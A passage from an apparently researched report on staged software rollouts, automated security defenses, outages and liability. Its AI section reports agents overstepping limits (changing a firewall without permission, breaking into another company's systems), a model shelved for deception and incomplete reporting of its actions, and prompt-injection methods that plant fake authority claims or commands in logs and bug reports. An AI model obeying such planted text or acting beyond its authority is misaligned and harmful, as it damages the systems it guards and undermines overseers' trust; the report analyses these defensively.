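If a fault strikes a fraction *f* of machines, each randomly chosen canary escapes it with probability 1 − *f*. All *n* canaries escape with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one fails is

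1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 percent of machines, updating 300 machines first, as canaries, gives a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of seeing it at least once. In general, a 95 percent chance requires about 3/*f* canaries, where *f* is the fraction of machines the fault affects. A fault that affects one machine in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 canaries, and would show up among 300 only 26 percent of the time.

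The formula treats any failure as a warning, but computers also crash for other reasons. Suppose 1 percent of machines crash on an ordinary day. Among 300 canaries, about three would crash without the faulty patch and about six with it. If the software stops the rollout at six crashes, it will catch the fault only about 55 percent of the time and will stop about 8 percent of good patches. With 3,000 canaries, about 30 would crash without the faulty patch and about 60 with it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

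Canaries also have to resemble the rest of the fleet. Suppose the company uses its IT staff's new laptops as canaries, and the fault strikes only the 1,000 old desktops that run label printers. Then *f* is 1 percent for the fleet but zero for the laptops, so adding more laptops will not reveal the fault. McAfee's testing failed similarly because it had no machine with the affected combination of software. Microsoft's David Weston presents *deployment rings*, the groups in a staged rollout, as a guard against "false assumptions" about location and hardware, according to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*. That works only if the early rings contain a mix of locations and hardware.

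Faults that appear late are harder to catch. If a fault occurs at random, extra canaries can make up for a short wait, because the chance of catching it depends on the number of machines multiplied by the hours. A fault that occurs on each machine about once in 1,000 hours has a 70 percent chance of appearing among 300 canaries within four hours. But a fault in the code that runs the monthly payroll won't appear on any machine until payday. A fault that needs heavy load may not appear until most of the fleet has the change, as with the July update that caused Microsoft's November 2026 outage.

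### A fleet of 100,000 machines

The best length for a rollout depends on how likely attackers are to reach a machine while it waits. Suppose 1 percent of the company's patches are faulty, and a faulty one disables a tenth of the machines it reaches. The company can release a patch in three ways:

- to all 100,000 machines immediately
- over four hours, with the later groups getting it after one, two and four hours
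- over a week, with the later groups getting it after one, three and seven days

Assume the canaries reveal 80 percent of faults in the four-hour rollout and 95 percent in the one-week rollout, and that any fault they miss reaches the whole fleet.

If a patch has a 1 in 100 chance of a fault that disables 10,000 machines, releasing it everywhere immediately disables 100 machines on average. In a staged rollout, the fault disables only 100 machines if the canaries, which receive the patch first, reveal it. If the canaries run for four hours before the wider release, they have an 80% chance of revealing the fault, so the average loss is 0.01 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10,000), or about 21 machines. If they run for a week, the average is about 6.

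Meanwhile, attackers can reach the machines that are still waiting. Over four hours, the waiting totals 9,000 × 1 + 40,000 × 2 + 50,000 × 4, or 289,000 machine-hours. Over a week, it totals about 11.5 million. The table adds the two kinds of harm, counting each compromised machine as ten disabled ones.

| Hourly chance that attackers compromise an unpatched machine | Immediate release | Four-hour rollout | One-week rollout |
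|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 21 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 24 | 121 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 310 | 11,400 |

At 1 in 100 million, attackers would compromise one machine in the whole unpatched fleet about every six weeks, and the one-week rollout does best. At 1 in 10,000, they would compromise ten machines an hour, and the company should release the patch immediately if these are its only choices. Immediate release becomes better than the four-hour rollout at about 1 in 36,000.

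Even under heavy attack, however, a very short canary stage can be better than none. Suppose the company patches 1,000 canaries, waits half an hour, and then patches everyone else. If 80 percent of faults still show up in the canaries in that time, the total in the bottom row is about 70. This supports Souppaya and Scarfone's advice to use a canary even in an emergency. The CrowdStrike fault would have shown up well within half an hour.

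The averages leave out one danger of a fast rollout and one of a slow rollout. A failure of 10,000 machines at once does more harm than 100 separate failures of 100 machines each. While some machines remain unpatched, an intruder on one of them may also reach patched ones, for instance with a stolen password.

### The last machines in line

The table assumes a constant chance of attack, but releasing a patch raises it. An attacker who is also a customer can get the patch as soon as the canaries do and compare it with the old code, as exploit_agent did. If the rollout is slow, many machines will still be unpatched when the exploit is ready.

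Suppose the chance of attack is 1 in 100 million for the first day, then rises to 1 in 10,000 because an exploit is circulating. On the first day, the one-week rollout looks like the best choice. But if the company keeps to that schedule, attackers will compromise about 900 machines, compared with almost none with the four-hour rollout. The company therefore needs a way to speed up a rollout that has already begun.

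A provider that patches only its own servers has less of this problem, because attackers don't get a copy of the code.

Patching exposed machines first reduces the danger. Suppose that in the bottom row of the table, nine in ten attacks hit 5,000 machines that face the internet. If the company spread those machines evenly across the groups of a four-hour rollout, attackers would compromise about 29 machines in all. If it put all 5,000 in the group patched after one hour, the total would be about 12.

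Exposed machines are often important ones, which operators usually want to change last. Cloudflare updates services for free customers first and moves more slowly on its most critical segments. That order helps limit outages, but if attackers are already using a flaw, it leaves the most valuable systems vulnerable longest.

The company can also protect waiting machines with a mitigation, such as a filter rule. If the rule stopped nine in ten attacks, the four-hour rollout's total in the bottom row would fall from 310 to about 50, and staging would again be better than immediate release. The rule could itself cause an outage, as Cloudflare's did in 2019, so it needs a canary stage too, even if only for a few minutes.

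Shorter stages also help, provided they last long enough to reveal common faults. Under pressure, companies may make them too short. US officials blamed the push to fix vulnerabilities for the outages of November 2026, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). That explanation doesn't fit the two largest outages well, but a company that skips its canaries to finish sooner does risk causing an outage.

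### Caps, exclusions and spare systems

Containment is harder to stage than patching. A company can try a new detection rule on a few machines first, but once ransomware is spreading, the company can't wait a day to see how the first isolation went. It can instead cap how many machines its software may isolate in an hour. With a cap of 50, a faulty rule that would have isolated 5,000 laptops takes 50 offline before a person must decide whether to continue.

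A cap on how many computers the software can change would also limit its response to a real attack. If ransomware encrypts 20 computers a minute, the software could reach a cap of 50 in two and a half minutes. It should therefore call someone well before then, and it could still take narrower actions after reaching the cap, such as blocking the one account that is spreading the ransomware.

An outage at Cloudflare shows how a cap can limit how far a bad change spreads. Cloudflare announces blocks of internet addresses, called *prefixes*, to the rest of the internet for the customers who own them. Staff used to remove these prefixes by hand on request, but Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the company wrote software to do this automatically. The software was supposed to retrieve only the prefixes awaiting deletion from the address database. Because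 it left part of the query blank, the database returned every customer-owned prefix, and the software began deleting them all.

Cloudflare's software had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Tuber and Trumic attribute the limited damage to the change taking effect gradually. But no automatic check stopped the software, and a faster program would have deleted far more before the engineer found it. At the average pace of 22 a minute, a cap of 50 prefixes would have stopped it in a little over two minutes. Cloudflare now plans a "circuit breaker" that halts changes when they happen too quickly or affect too much at once.

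An organization can also list systems that software may never act on automatically. As with Microsoft's exemptions, the listed servers are often the ones an intruder most wants. It may be better to forbid only particular actions, so that software can't isolate the hospital's records server but can still block a stolen account from using it. A list can also protect files. If McAfee's software had refused to remove genuine copies of core Windows files, the faulty definition would have done little harm. These lists need regular review because machines' roles change.

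A system and its backup should be in different update groups. Suppose a hospital has two records servers so that one can take over if the other fails, and 1 percent of patches would break both. If the hospital updates them together, it loses both servers in 1 percent of updates. If it updates one first and notices 80 percent of the faults before updating the other, it loses both in 0.2 percent.

Once both servers have the patch, a fault that appears late can still break both at once. The hospital could keep one server a version behind. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* says customers could already run its main program one or two versions behind on chosen machines. Staying a version behind is sensible for new features but works poorly for security patches, because the older server keeps the vulnerability.

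### Recovery when a machine won't start

Ordinary rollback software can't run on a computer that crashes before Windows finishes loading, which is why technicians had to repair so many machines by hand in 2024. Windows now has a feature for computers that can't start. According to Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery*, a computer that repeatedly fails to start can switch to a separate recovery system, connect to the network, look for a fix through Windows Update, install it and restart.

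Quick Machine Recovery depends on Microsoft publishing a fix first, and it doesn't return the computer to an earlier state, as Miller (2025) points out in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*. It works only over a wired connection or Wi-Fi with a shared password, which rules out wireless networks where each employee has a separate login. It is also off by default on computers that organizations manage, including most of those in hospitals and airlines. In a preview of another tool, Microsoft lets administrators approve and schedule the recovery fixes, so a repair could wait for approval too.

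Point-in-time restore returns a Windows computer to a saved state without waiting for a published fix. It became generally available in June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Point-in-time restore for Windows is generally available* (2026), but it is off by default on managed devices until a later version of Windows. It also reverts local files, so a user could lose work saved on the computer since the last restore point, and the computer could lose a security patch installed since then. Microsoft reports that organizations with recent restore points recovered more quickly from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage.

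In January 2026, a Windows security update left some computers unable to start. Windows Central's *Windows 11's January update is breaking PCs* reports that two emergency updates did not fix the problem and advises owners to remove the original update manually from the recovery system. Automatic recovery that relies on a published fix could not help while Microsoft had none.

### What the companies changed

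Before their outages, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare released new versions of their software in stages, but not the small, urgent changes that keep defenses up to date. One such change caused a two-hour outage at Cloudflare in November 2025, when its systems automatically sent out faulty data for a machine-learning model that detects bots.

CrowdStrike now releases content updates in rings. Its *One Year Later* (2025) says customers can set separate schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or stay on a particular content version. The company's software can also detect when a computer is crashing repeatedly and move it into safe mode. These changes directly address the causes of the 2024 outage, but the company's account includes no independent test and no example of the rings stopping a bad update.

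Microsoft now requires its security partners to release updates gradually, in rings, while monitoring for problems (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). It is also working on letting security products run outside the Windows kernel, where a crash is less likely to bring down the whole computer. CrowdStrike says it will evaluate this option but that access to the kernel "remains critical" for now. Neither change would have prevented Microsoft's own outage in November 2026, since Microsoft had rolled that update out over several weeks.

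Cloudflare has published the most detail about its staged rollouts. By May 2026 it had built a system called Snapstone that releases configuration changes gradually, checks the results and automatically rolls back changes that cause problems. If a server receives data it can't read, it now keeps using the last version that worked. If no working version is available, some services let traffic through unchecked, which keeps websites available but may also admit bots. When Cloudflare announced the reforms in December 2025, customers' own settings still took effect worldwide within seconds.

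Cloudflare says these changes would have prevented both of its global outages in late 2025. The February 2026 outage tested the reforms before they were complete. The faulty software was part of the reforms, and Snapstone's protections did not yet cover the address system. Stopping the deletions took 50 minutes, and restoring all the prefixes took more than four hours after that. Some customers' settings had disappeared from Cloudflare's servers, and engineers had to put them back by hand.

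Cloudflare also found that outages could lock its engineers out of the tools they needed for repairs. It set up backup access to 18 important services and practiced using it in April with more than 200 staff. Microsoft's customers had a related problem when their email failed in November. *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the failure raised concerns about whether critical security alerts would arrive. A company that sends its rollout alerts only by email could fail to notice that an update has broken its email.

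### Whether staging can replace approval

A canary stage is often a better safeguard than a reviewer against faults that quickly crash machines. A colleague approved Cloudflare's 2019 firewall rule, but a trial on a few busy servers would probably have exposed the fault. Installing a patch without review is worthwhile when *aL* > *pC*, and staging reduces *C*, the harm from a mistake. In the fleet example, a faulty patch disables 10,000 machines if the company releases it to all of them at once, but about 2,080 on average in a four-hour rollout. An unreviewed patch therefore needs only about a fifth as much expected benefit to be worth installing.

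Staging does not raise *a*, the chance that the patch stops an attack. If a patch leaves the vulnerability open, the canaries will look healthy, and so will the other 99,000 machines. They would also look healthy with the booking patch that stopped the crash but let the clinic accept too many patients. Catching these errors takes better tests or someone who understands what the program is supposed to do.

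A staged rollout also requires multiple similar machines. A hospital with only one records server can test a patch on a copy, but the copy won't have the same users or connections.

Cloudflare's February outage shows why limiting the damage from a mistake is different from preventing it. Colleagues had reviewed the faulty code, but their review did not prevent the outage. An employee removing one customer's IP prefixes by hand would be very unlikely to have deleted everyone else's too. Capping deletions at 50 prefixes would have spared most customers, but those 50 would still have gone offline.

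## Automated defenses that are manipulated or exceed their task

Caps and canaries limit accidental damage, but an attacker can plan around them, for example by tricking software into isolating one vital server instead of 5,000 laptops. Autonomous defenses are attractive targets because they already have powers an intruder would want. A hospital's security software can disconnect the hospital's computers from the network, reads text written by strangers, and accepts updates from a vendor with thousands of other customers. If it acts without approval, a successful deception takes effect immediately.

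### False signals

Attackers can forge the source address of internet traffic. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) describes how someone did this in October 2024 to target Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through volunteers' servers, called relays. The attacker sent connection requests that seemed to come from the relays. Monitoring systems wrongly flagged the relays as scanning for weaknesses and automatically sent complaints to the relays' hosting companies.

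The complaints began on October 20, and investigators had the source shut down on November 7. Only a few relays went offline and Tor's users noticed nothing, but some operators had to get suspended accounts reinstated. Osservatorio Nessuno (2024), an Italian digital rights group, says hosting companies usually take a server down after a few complaints, mostly without an appeal.

An attacker who forges a source address doesn't receive the replies, which go to the address's real owner, so a defense is harder to fool if it waits for a two-way exchange before blocking anyone. *REMOTEGATE* (2017) describes a design that uses such an exchange when a server sends a gateway requests to block traffic, and the server can block only traffic to itself. The exchange doesn't help against an attacker who controls real machines, and *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* advises designers to assume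 that an adversary may be present in thousands of networks.

### Text that a model takes as an instruction

Language models read instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an attacker can change what a model does by hiding instructions in its data. This is called *prompt injection*. Security logs are an easy place to hide instructions because they record what visitors type. An attacker could write to the clinic's AI analyst by filling in the booking form. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that decoy systems, which defenders set up to attract intruders, can make this worse by giving attackers another place to write.

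Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, on artificial logs with 120 malicious entries per test. Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions never made the model label an attack harmless, but false claims to be a security administrator did so 68 percent of the time. When the model summarized the logs instead, text that imitated the end of the log made it omit or play down the attack in 96 percent of cases. Across all the tests, the strongest defense cut the average success rate of these manipulations from 26.6 to 11.8 percent.

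A model that can run commands can be manipulated into running an attacker's commands, as well as into mislabeling an attack. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this by planting commands in cloud logs and similar records, with many of the commands disguised as routine repair advice. Eight models each received 32 such records five times. The test system intercepted every command before it could run.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued it after being told not to make fixes | Issued a dangerous command when there was no attack |
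|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Detecting an attack didn't always keep a model safe. Sonnet flagged the planted text in 72 percent of trials and never issued the planted command, but in 19 percent it issued a different command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. The software classed commands by matching text patterns, so some of them may have been reasonable. Google's filter caught none of the 32 planted texts and Microsoft's caught one, although both recognized the same texts outside a log.

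An attacker may be able to manipulate an AI agent without giving it an order. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Using only the systems' public interfaces, they caused errors whose log entries contained a false explanation and a harmful "repair," such as installing an old version with known flaws. The agents chose the harmful repair in about 90 percent of 180 trials. Ordinary prompt injections all failed in the setup that was easiest to attack. The false explanations worked in 84 percent of trials with GPT-4.1, the newer of the two models, and in 96 percent with GPT-4o.

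Both models date from before 2026, and newer ones may be harder to fool. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) tested AI agents built to attack computers. It likewise found that modern models mostly recognize explicit injections, but staged evidence still misled the agents in 97.8 percent of its experiments.

Repair agents have a similar weakness, because anyone can report a bug to an open-source project. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025), 46 of 51 malicious reports led an agent to write a patch that served the attacker's purpose. Thirteen of the 46 only wasted computing time or reviewers' effort, but another 13 brought back vulnerabilities the projects had already fixed.

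Tests and scanners don't reliably catch the vulnerable patches that AI repair agents write when a bug report misleads them. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested three models on 750 misleading reports, each of which described a real bug but also asked for something unsafe. With each model, about half of the reports led to a vulnerable patch. Of the vulnerable patches that passed the tests, one scanning tool flagged 32 to 40 percent and another flagged 10 to 13 percent.

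### Capture of the update channel

Attackers can misuse a security product without deceiving it if they control its updates. On January 20, 2026, intruders used a regional update server of eScan, an Indian antivirus program, to send customers malware for about two hours. According to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026), the developer says it isolated the server within an hour of detecting the problem and took its whole update system offline for more than eight hours.

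The malware blocked further updates, so the developer couldn't send an automatic repair. It also changed the date of the last update to make the antivirus program look current. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) reports that hundreds of machines encountered the malware, but Kaspersky is a competitor and could count only the machines it had data from. The malicious file had an invalid digital signature, so a strict signature check might have stopped it.

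Two months later, attackers compromised Trivy, a free tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build their software, often with access to passwords and keys. The attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on one Trivy component to code that stole these secrets, so even projects that had not chosen to update ran the malicious code. The real scan then ran, so users saw the results they expected.

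The attackers had first broken in weeks earlier, and the maintainers had replaced only some of the stolen credentials. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), that component was unsafe for about 12 hours. The company's paid products were not affected because they adopt new Trivy versions later, after a security review.

Canaries offer little protection against this kind of attack, because the scans worked normally and no machine crashed. Waiting a day would have helped, since others discovered the theft in the meantime, but delays also leave known flaws open longer.

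### Agents that exceed their task

An AI agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a study of a popular open-source agent, describes how a simple request for a security diagnosis ended in a complete outage. The agent changed the firewall without permission and shut down services, although each step seemed reasonable given the one before. In Shah's experiment, Llama issued dangerous commands in 44 percent of trials with harmless records. Some of those records listed repairs that staff had already made, which tested whether models would repeat them.

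On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized task and reporting what it had done. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

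These cases show that capable general-purpose models can exceed their authority without an attacker's help, and that a newer model isn't always better behaved. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it did release, stayed within its authorized scope better than the model before it. The cases don't show how often a defensive product would exceed its authority. A product that can only isolate laptops might isolate the wrong one, but it can't rewrite a firewall. A repair agent with full control of a hospital's servers would be much more like the models in these tests.

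The reporting problem matters for defenses that people review only afterward. If an agent might leave an action out of its own report, the organization needs a separate record that the agent can't edit.

### Many customers, one failure

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance per year that an attacker manipulates their defensive software. If the hospitals use unrelated products, about ten will fail in a typical year, and their neighbors can take their patients. If all 1,000 use the same model in the same way, an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest. In the extreme case, the average is still ten failures a year, but there is a 1 percent chance each year that all 1,000 fail together, leaving no neighboring hospital to take patients.

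Attackers also have more reason to develop a better attack when many organizations use the same product. A trick that costs $1 million to develop may not be profitable against one hospital, but it could be against 1,000 that share a product. According to the security vendor Phoenix Security (2026), more than 10,000 automated workflows ran Trivy's components, so one set of stolen credentials gave the attackers a way into every workflow that used the altered labels.

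The large differences between models in Shah's experiment suggest that using a variety of models would help. Having one company's model check the actions that another company's model proposes would also help. But variety costs money, and a small clinic is probably safer with a good, widely used product than with a bad, uncommon one. A shared vendor can also fix a weakness for every customer at once, unless the attacker has blocked updates.

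### When attacks are cheap to imitate

Under the threshold rule, the software should act when *q*, the chance that an attack is real, exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). For the hospital's records server at night, this threshold was just under 4 percent. If the server gets 100 alerts of a certain kind a year and ten are real, *q* is 10 percent and the software should act at once.

Suppose an attacker learns to trigger the same alert with almost no effort. After 161 fake alerts, only ten of the 261 alerts are real, and *q* falls below the threshold. If the software keeps acting on the alert, the attacker can take the records offline at will, but if it stops, a real intruder gets more time. The software therefore needs stronger evidence before it acts.

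A second sign of attack can provide that evidence, as it does with ordinary false alarms, but only if the attacker can't easily fake it too.

An attacker can also raise the threshold by choosing a time when a disconnection would be more expensive. If a disconnection during a busy night costs $3 million instead of $1 million, the threshold goes from just under 4 percent to about 11 percent. Even without any fakes, the original alerts would then be too weak to act on.

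Records from ordinary operation can't show how much imitation to expect. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) found that alerts on its test network differed clearly between attacks and other times. But the number of alerts also rose with the number of visitors, so an attacker might blur the difference by sending harmless traffic.

### Limiting what a deceived defense can do

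Requiring independent signals makes an automated defense harder to deceive. Before isolating a server, software could require both a suspicious log entry and evidence from a separate sensor. Two models reading the same false log entry don't count as independent. An intruder who already controls the server may be able to fake several signals at once, and waiting for a second signal gives a real attack more time.

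Narrow permissions limit the damage when deception works. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* that the training institute SANS and Amazon's cloud business regard written instructions to an agent as suggestions. They recommend blocking every action that the organization hasn't specifically allowed. Shah's results support this view, since Llama issued planted commands in 30 percent of trials even after being told not to make fixes. But containment software needs permission to isolate machines, and attackers can exploit that permission with a false signal.

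**Separating reading from acting** keeps an attacker's words away from the part of the system that acts. One model could read the logs and pass on only a machine's number and a choice from a short list. A second program, which never sees the logs, would then check that choice against fixed rules. The attacker could no longer get an arbitrary command through, but could still influence the choice. When Pandey and Bhujang limited their model to fixed labels, false claims of authority still worked 33 percent of the time.

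Pasquini and colleagues go further and remove text that outsiders could have written before the agent reads the log. This stopped their attacks without making the agents worse at diagnosing faults, which rarely requires a visitor's exact words. But security work often requires them, as in the clinic example, where the database code that the attacker typed into the booking page is the main evidence of the attack.

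### What an approver would see

Requiring approval lets a person refuse a harmful action, but it doesn't help when the software fails to propose a necessary one. If planted text makes an AI analyst describe an attack as routine traffic, nobody is asked to approve containment. Organizations that require approval for containment would therefore also have to check some of the alerts the AI dismissed.

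The software's explanation for an action it proposes can be convincing. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents supported the attacker's false story with true details the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the server program. They expect these details to make a human reviewer more likely to approve the harmful repair. The Trivy attackers copied the names, dates and descriptions of earlier changes, so a quick look at the project's history would also have reassured a reviewer.

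The original evidence often looks much stranger than the summary. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' examples, the field for a user's name contained advice on upgrading the server. An engineer reading that entry would probably wonder why a user had such a name. In the Tor case, a volunteer found that most of the relays were not sending the kind of traffic the complaints described, but some people who handled the complaints refused to investigate.

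An approver is therefore most likely to detect manipulation when they can see the original log entry, a clear label on any text that came from outside, and a second source to check. Reading all of that takes minutes, which an overloaded approver won't have.

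## Who may authorize a change and who answers for it

Defending a computer "without approval" can mean acting without the consent of the operator's staff or without the consent of the machine's owner. If a clinic sets its software to isolate suspicious laptops, no technician approves each isolation, but the clinic has agreed to the arrangement. A stranger who breaks into the clinic's booking server to fix a flaw acts without the clinic's consent, even if they thought carefully about the fix.

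### A worm that installed patches

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Somebody then released another worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer, all without asking the owner.

The patch was genuine. Welchia did harm mainly because its aggressive search for new computers swamped networks with traffic. Weafer of the security company Symantec says in Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* that some companies' employees couldn't reach critical systems, and that the worm was keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. *Urgent* (Pearson, 2003), an alert to university security staff, reports that some universities temporarily blocked the type of message Welchia used. The worm also got into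 Air Canada's network, according to OODA Loop.

The US Navy had held back Microsoft's patch for testing because earlier patches had caused problems and it wanted to avoid an outage. It was about to install the patch when the Welchia worm, which ran without anyone's approval, nearly stopped web service on 50,000 Navy computers, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Captain Chris Christopher said of the Navy's caution, "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you."

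In a mailing-list post that week, the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003) called the Navy's experience "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. That goes a little too far, since a slower-spreading worm would have caused much less congestion. But even a slow worm would restart computers regardless of what they were being used for, and their owners would have nobody to call. The worm's author could not estimate *C*, the cost of a wrongful action in the threshold rule.

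### Court orders in place of the owner's consent

In early 2021, attackers used zero-days in Microsoft Exchange email server software to plant *web shells*, small programs that let them control the servers remotely. Many owners removed the shells, but hundreds remained in the United States at the end of March. A magistrate in Houston then authorized the FBI to act, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. The FBI sent a command through one hacking group's remaining web shells that made each server delete the shell, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021).

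The FBI did not install Microsoft's patch or look for other malware, and the Justice Department warned owners that they still had to do both. Deleting a file that only an attacker uses is much less likely to disrupt an email server than installing a patch. But the servers stayed vulnerable, so another attacker could have planted a new web shell.

The FBI later removed PlugX, malware that hackers working for China had used to steal information. French police and the security company Sekoia had found a way to make infected computers delete it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that Sekoia's method was also used in ten countries under a legal framework. The U.S. operation covered about 4,258 computers and networks, many of them in homes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International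 Operation to Delete Malware*. Most owners of infected computers didn't know about the malware.

| Action | Legal authority | Testing beforehand | Notice to owners | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia, 2003 | None | None known | None | Slow or unusable networks |
| Exchange servers, 2021 | Court order from a federal magistrate | Not described in the announcement | Email from the FBI, or a message through a provider | None in the announcement |
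| PlugX, 2024–25 | Nine federal warrants | The FBI tested the commands and found no effect on legitimate functions | Message through internet providers | None in the announcement |

The agencies that carried out these operations also wrote the announcements, and an owner whose server failed might not have known why. Notice could also come late. The Record reports that the first PlugX warrant dates from August 2024 and that the authorities were able to delay public disclosure until January. Owners might also have mistaken an unexpected FBI email about a hacked server for a scam.

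In a 2024 operation, the FBI also deleted malware from privately owned routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over, and it changed their firewall settings to block remote management. The firewall change was a reversible mitigation rather than a patch, because owners could undo it by resetting the router.

All of these FBI operations had human approval, but not from the computers' owners. Nine warrants covered 4,258 computers and networks, about 470 per warrant, so the judges were approving a method and a class of targets rather than each deletion.

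### Active defense laws

Some governments have given themselves broader powers. Japan passed an active cyber defense law in May 2025 and is bringing it into force in stages through 2027. It lets police, and in some cases the military, enter and disable servers used in serious attacks. Attackers will have hijacked some of those servers from innocent companies. An independent commission must normally approve the action first, but in an emergency the authorities can act and notify it afterward.

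Australia's law on critical infrastructure comes closer to forced repair. During a serious cyberattack, the government can direct an operator to act. As a last resort, it can authorize the Australian Signals Directorate to change the operator's systems directly, but only if the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with the attack and the prime minister and defense minister both agree. These conditions make sense for a rare emergency, but meeting them would take far too long for routine patching.

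Private defenders have much less freedom. US law generally prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, even to fix it, so a security company that finds the clinic's flaw can report it but can't patch the server uninvited. A company that wants its AI to patch other people's machines therefore needs the owners' permission, usually through a contract.

### What Delta agreed to

Contracts for security software usually exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and cap other damages, often at about a year's fees. Without these limits, vendors would have to charge for the risk that one update grounds an airline. CrowdStrike's contract with Delta has both limits, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be in the "single-digit millions of dollars," according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over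 computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). That would be less than 2 percent of the $500 million Delta says it lost.

In its complaint, Delta Air Lines (2024) mainly claims that CrowdStrike changed Delta's computers without permission. Delta had left automatic updates off so that its staff could control changes, but the faulty content file arrived anyway. Delta also alleges that CrowdStrike didn't test the file on even one computer, release it in stages or provide a way to roll it back.

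The contract barred CrowdStrike from introducing any "unauthorized 'back door'" into Delta's systems, and Delta argues that the content updates used one. Microsoft tests and certifies security programs that run in the Windows kernel, but CrowdStrike's content files could change what its certified program did without a new certification. CrowdStrike has said these files are not kernel drivers. The dispute is partly about whether new data for an approved program counts as a new program. The same question would arise if a vendor replaced the AI model inside a product whose settings the customer had already approved.

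On May 16, 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims against CrowdStrike for computer trespass and gross negligence, and a narrower fraud claim. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that CrowdStrike acted without permission. CrowdStrike reported in June 2026 that both sides were still gathering evidence.

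Delta's choice of claims matters because of Georgia's *economic loss rule*, which generally stops a company from using negligence law to recover money it lost through a broken contract. NBC Philadelphia reports that CrowdStrike relied on this rule when it asked the judge to dismiss the case. A trespass claim may avoid the rule, since the law forbids computer trespass even without a contract. Proving gross negligence could also help Delta get past the cap, because Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse it. To support its claim of gross negligence, Delta points out that CrowdStrike's chief executive was McAfee's chief technology officer during McAfee's 2010 outage.

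CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on the airline's outdated systems and its refusal of help. Delta may therefore have to show how much of its loss any vendor could have prevented.

Others affected by the outage have had even more trouble recovering their losses. Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike, but a federal court dismissed their case because a law deregulating airlines overrides state claims about airline service (CrowdStrike, 2025). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. United Airlines has claimed on its cyber insurance, but its insurer, Homesite, has asked a court to rule that it owes nothing (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*).

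### How contracts change the incentive to act

A contract can give a vendor a reason to act too readily. CrowdStrike offers some customers a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a security breach, while its contract with Delta limits damages for an outage. Suppose a vendor would pay 10 percent of the loss from an attack it failed to stop but only 2 percent of the loss from wrongly isolating a server. With *C* and *L* both $1 million, the hospital's daytime threshold for isolating its records server was 50 percent. The vendor's would be 20,000/(20,000 + 100,000), or about 17 percent.

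Vendors also have reputations to protect, and a cap doesn't shield them from every cost. CrowdStrike recorded about $18 million in expenses related to the outage in the three months to April 2026, nearly two years afterward. Still, a hospital that lets the vendor choose the threshold should check whose losses it reflects.

### Who pays for an AI's bad patch

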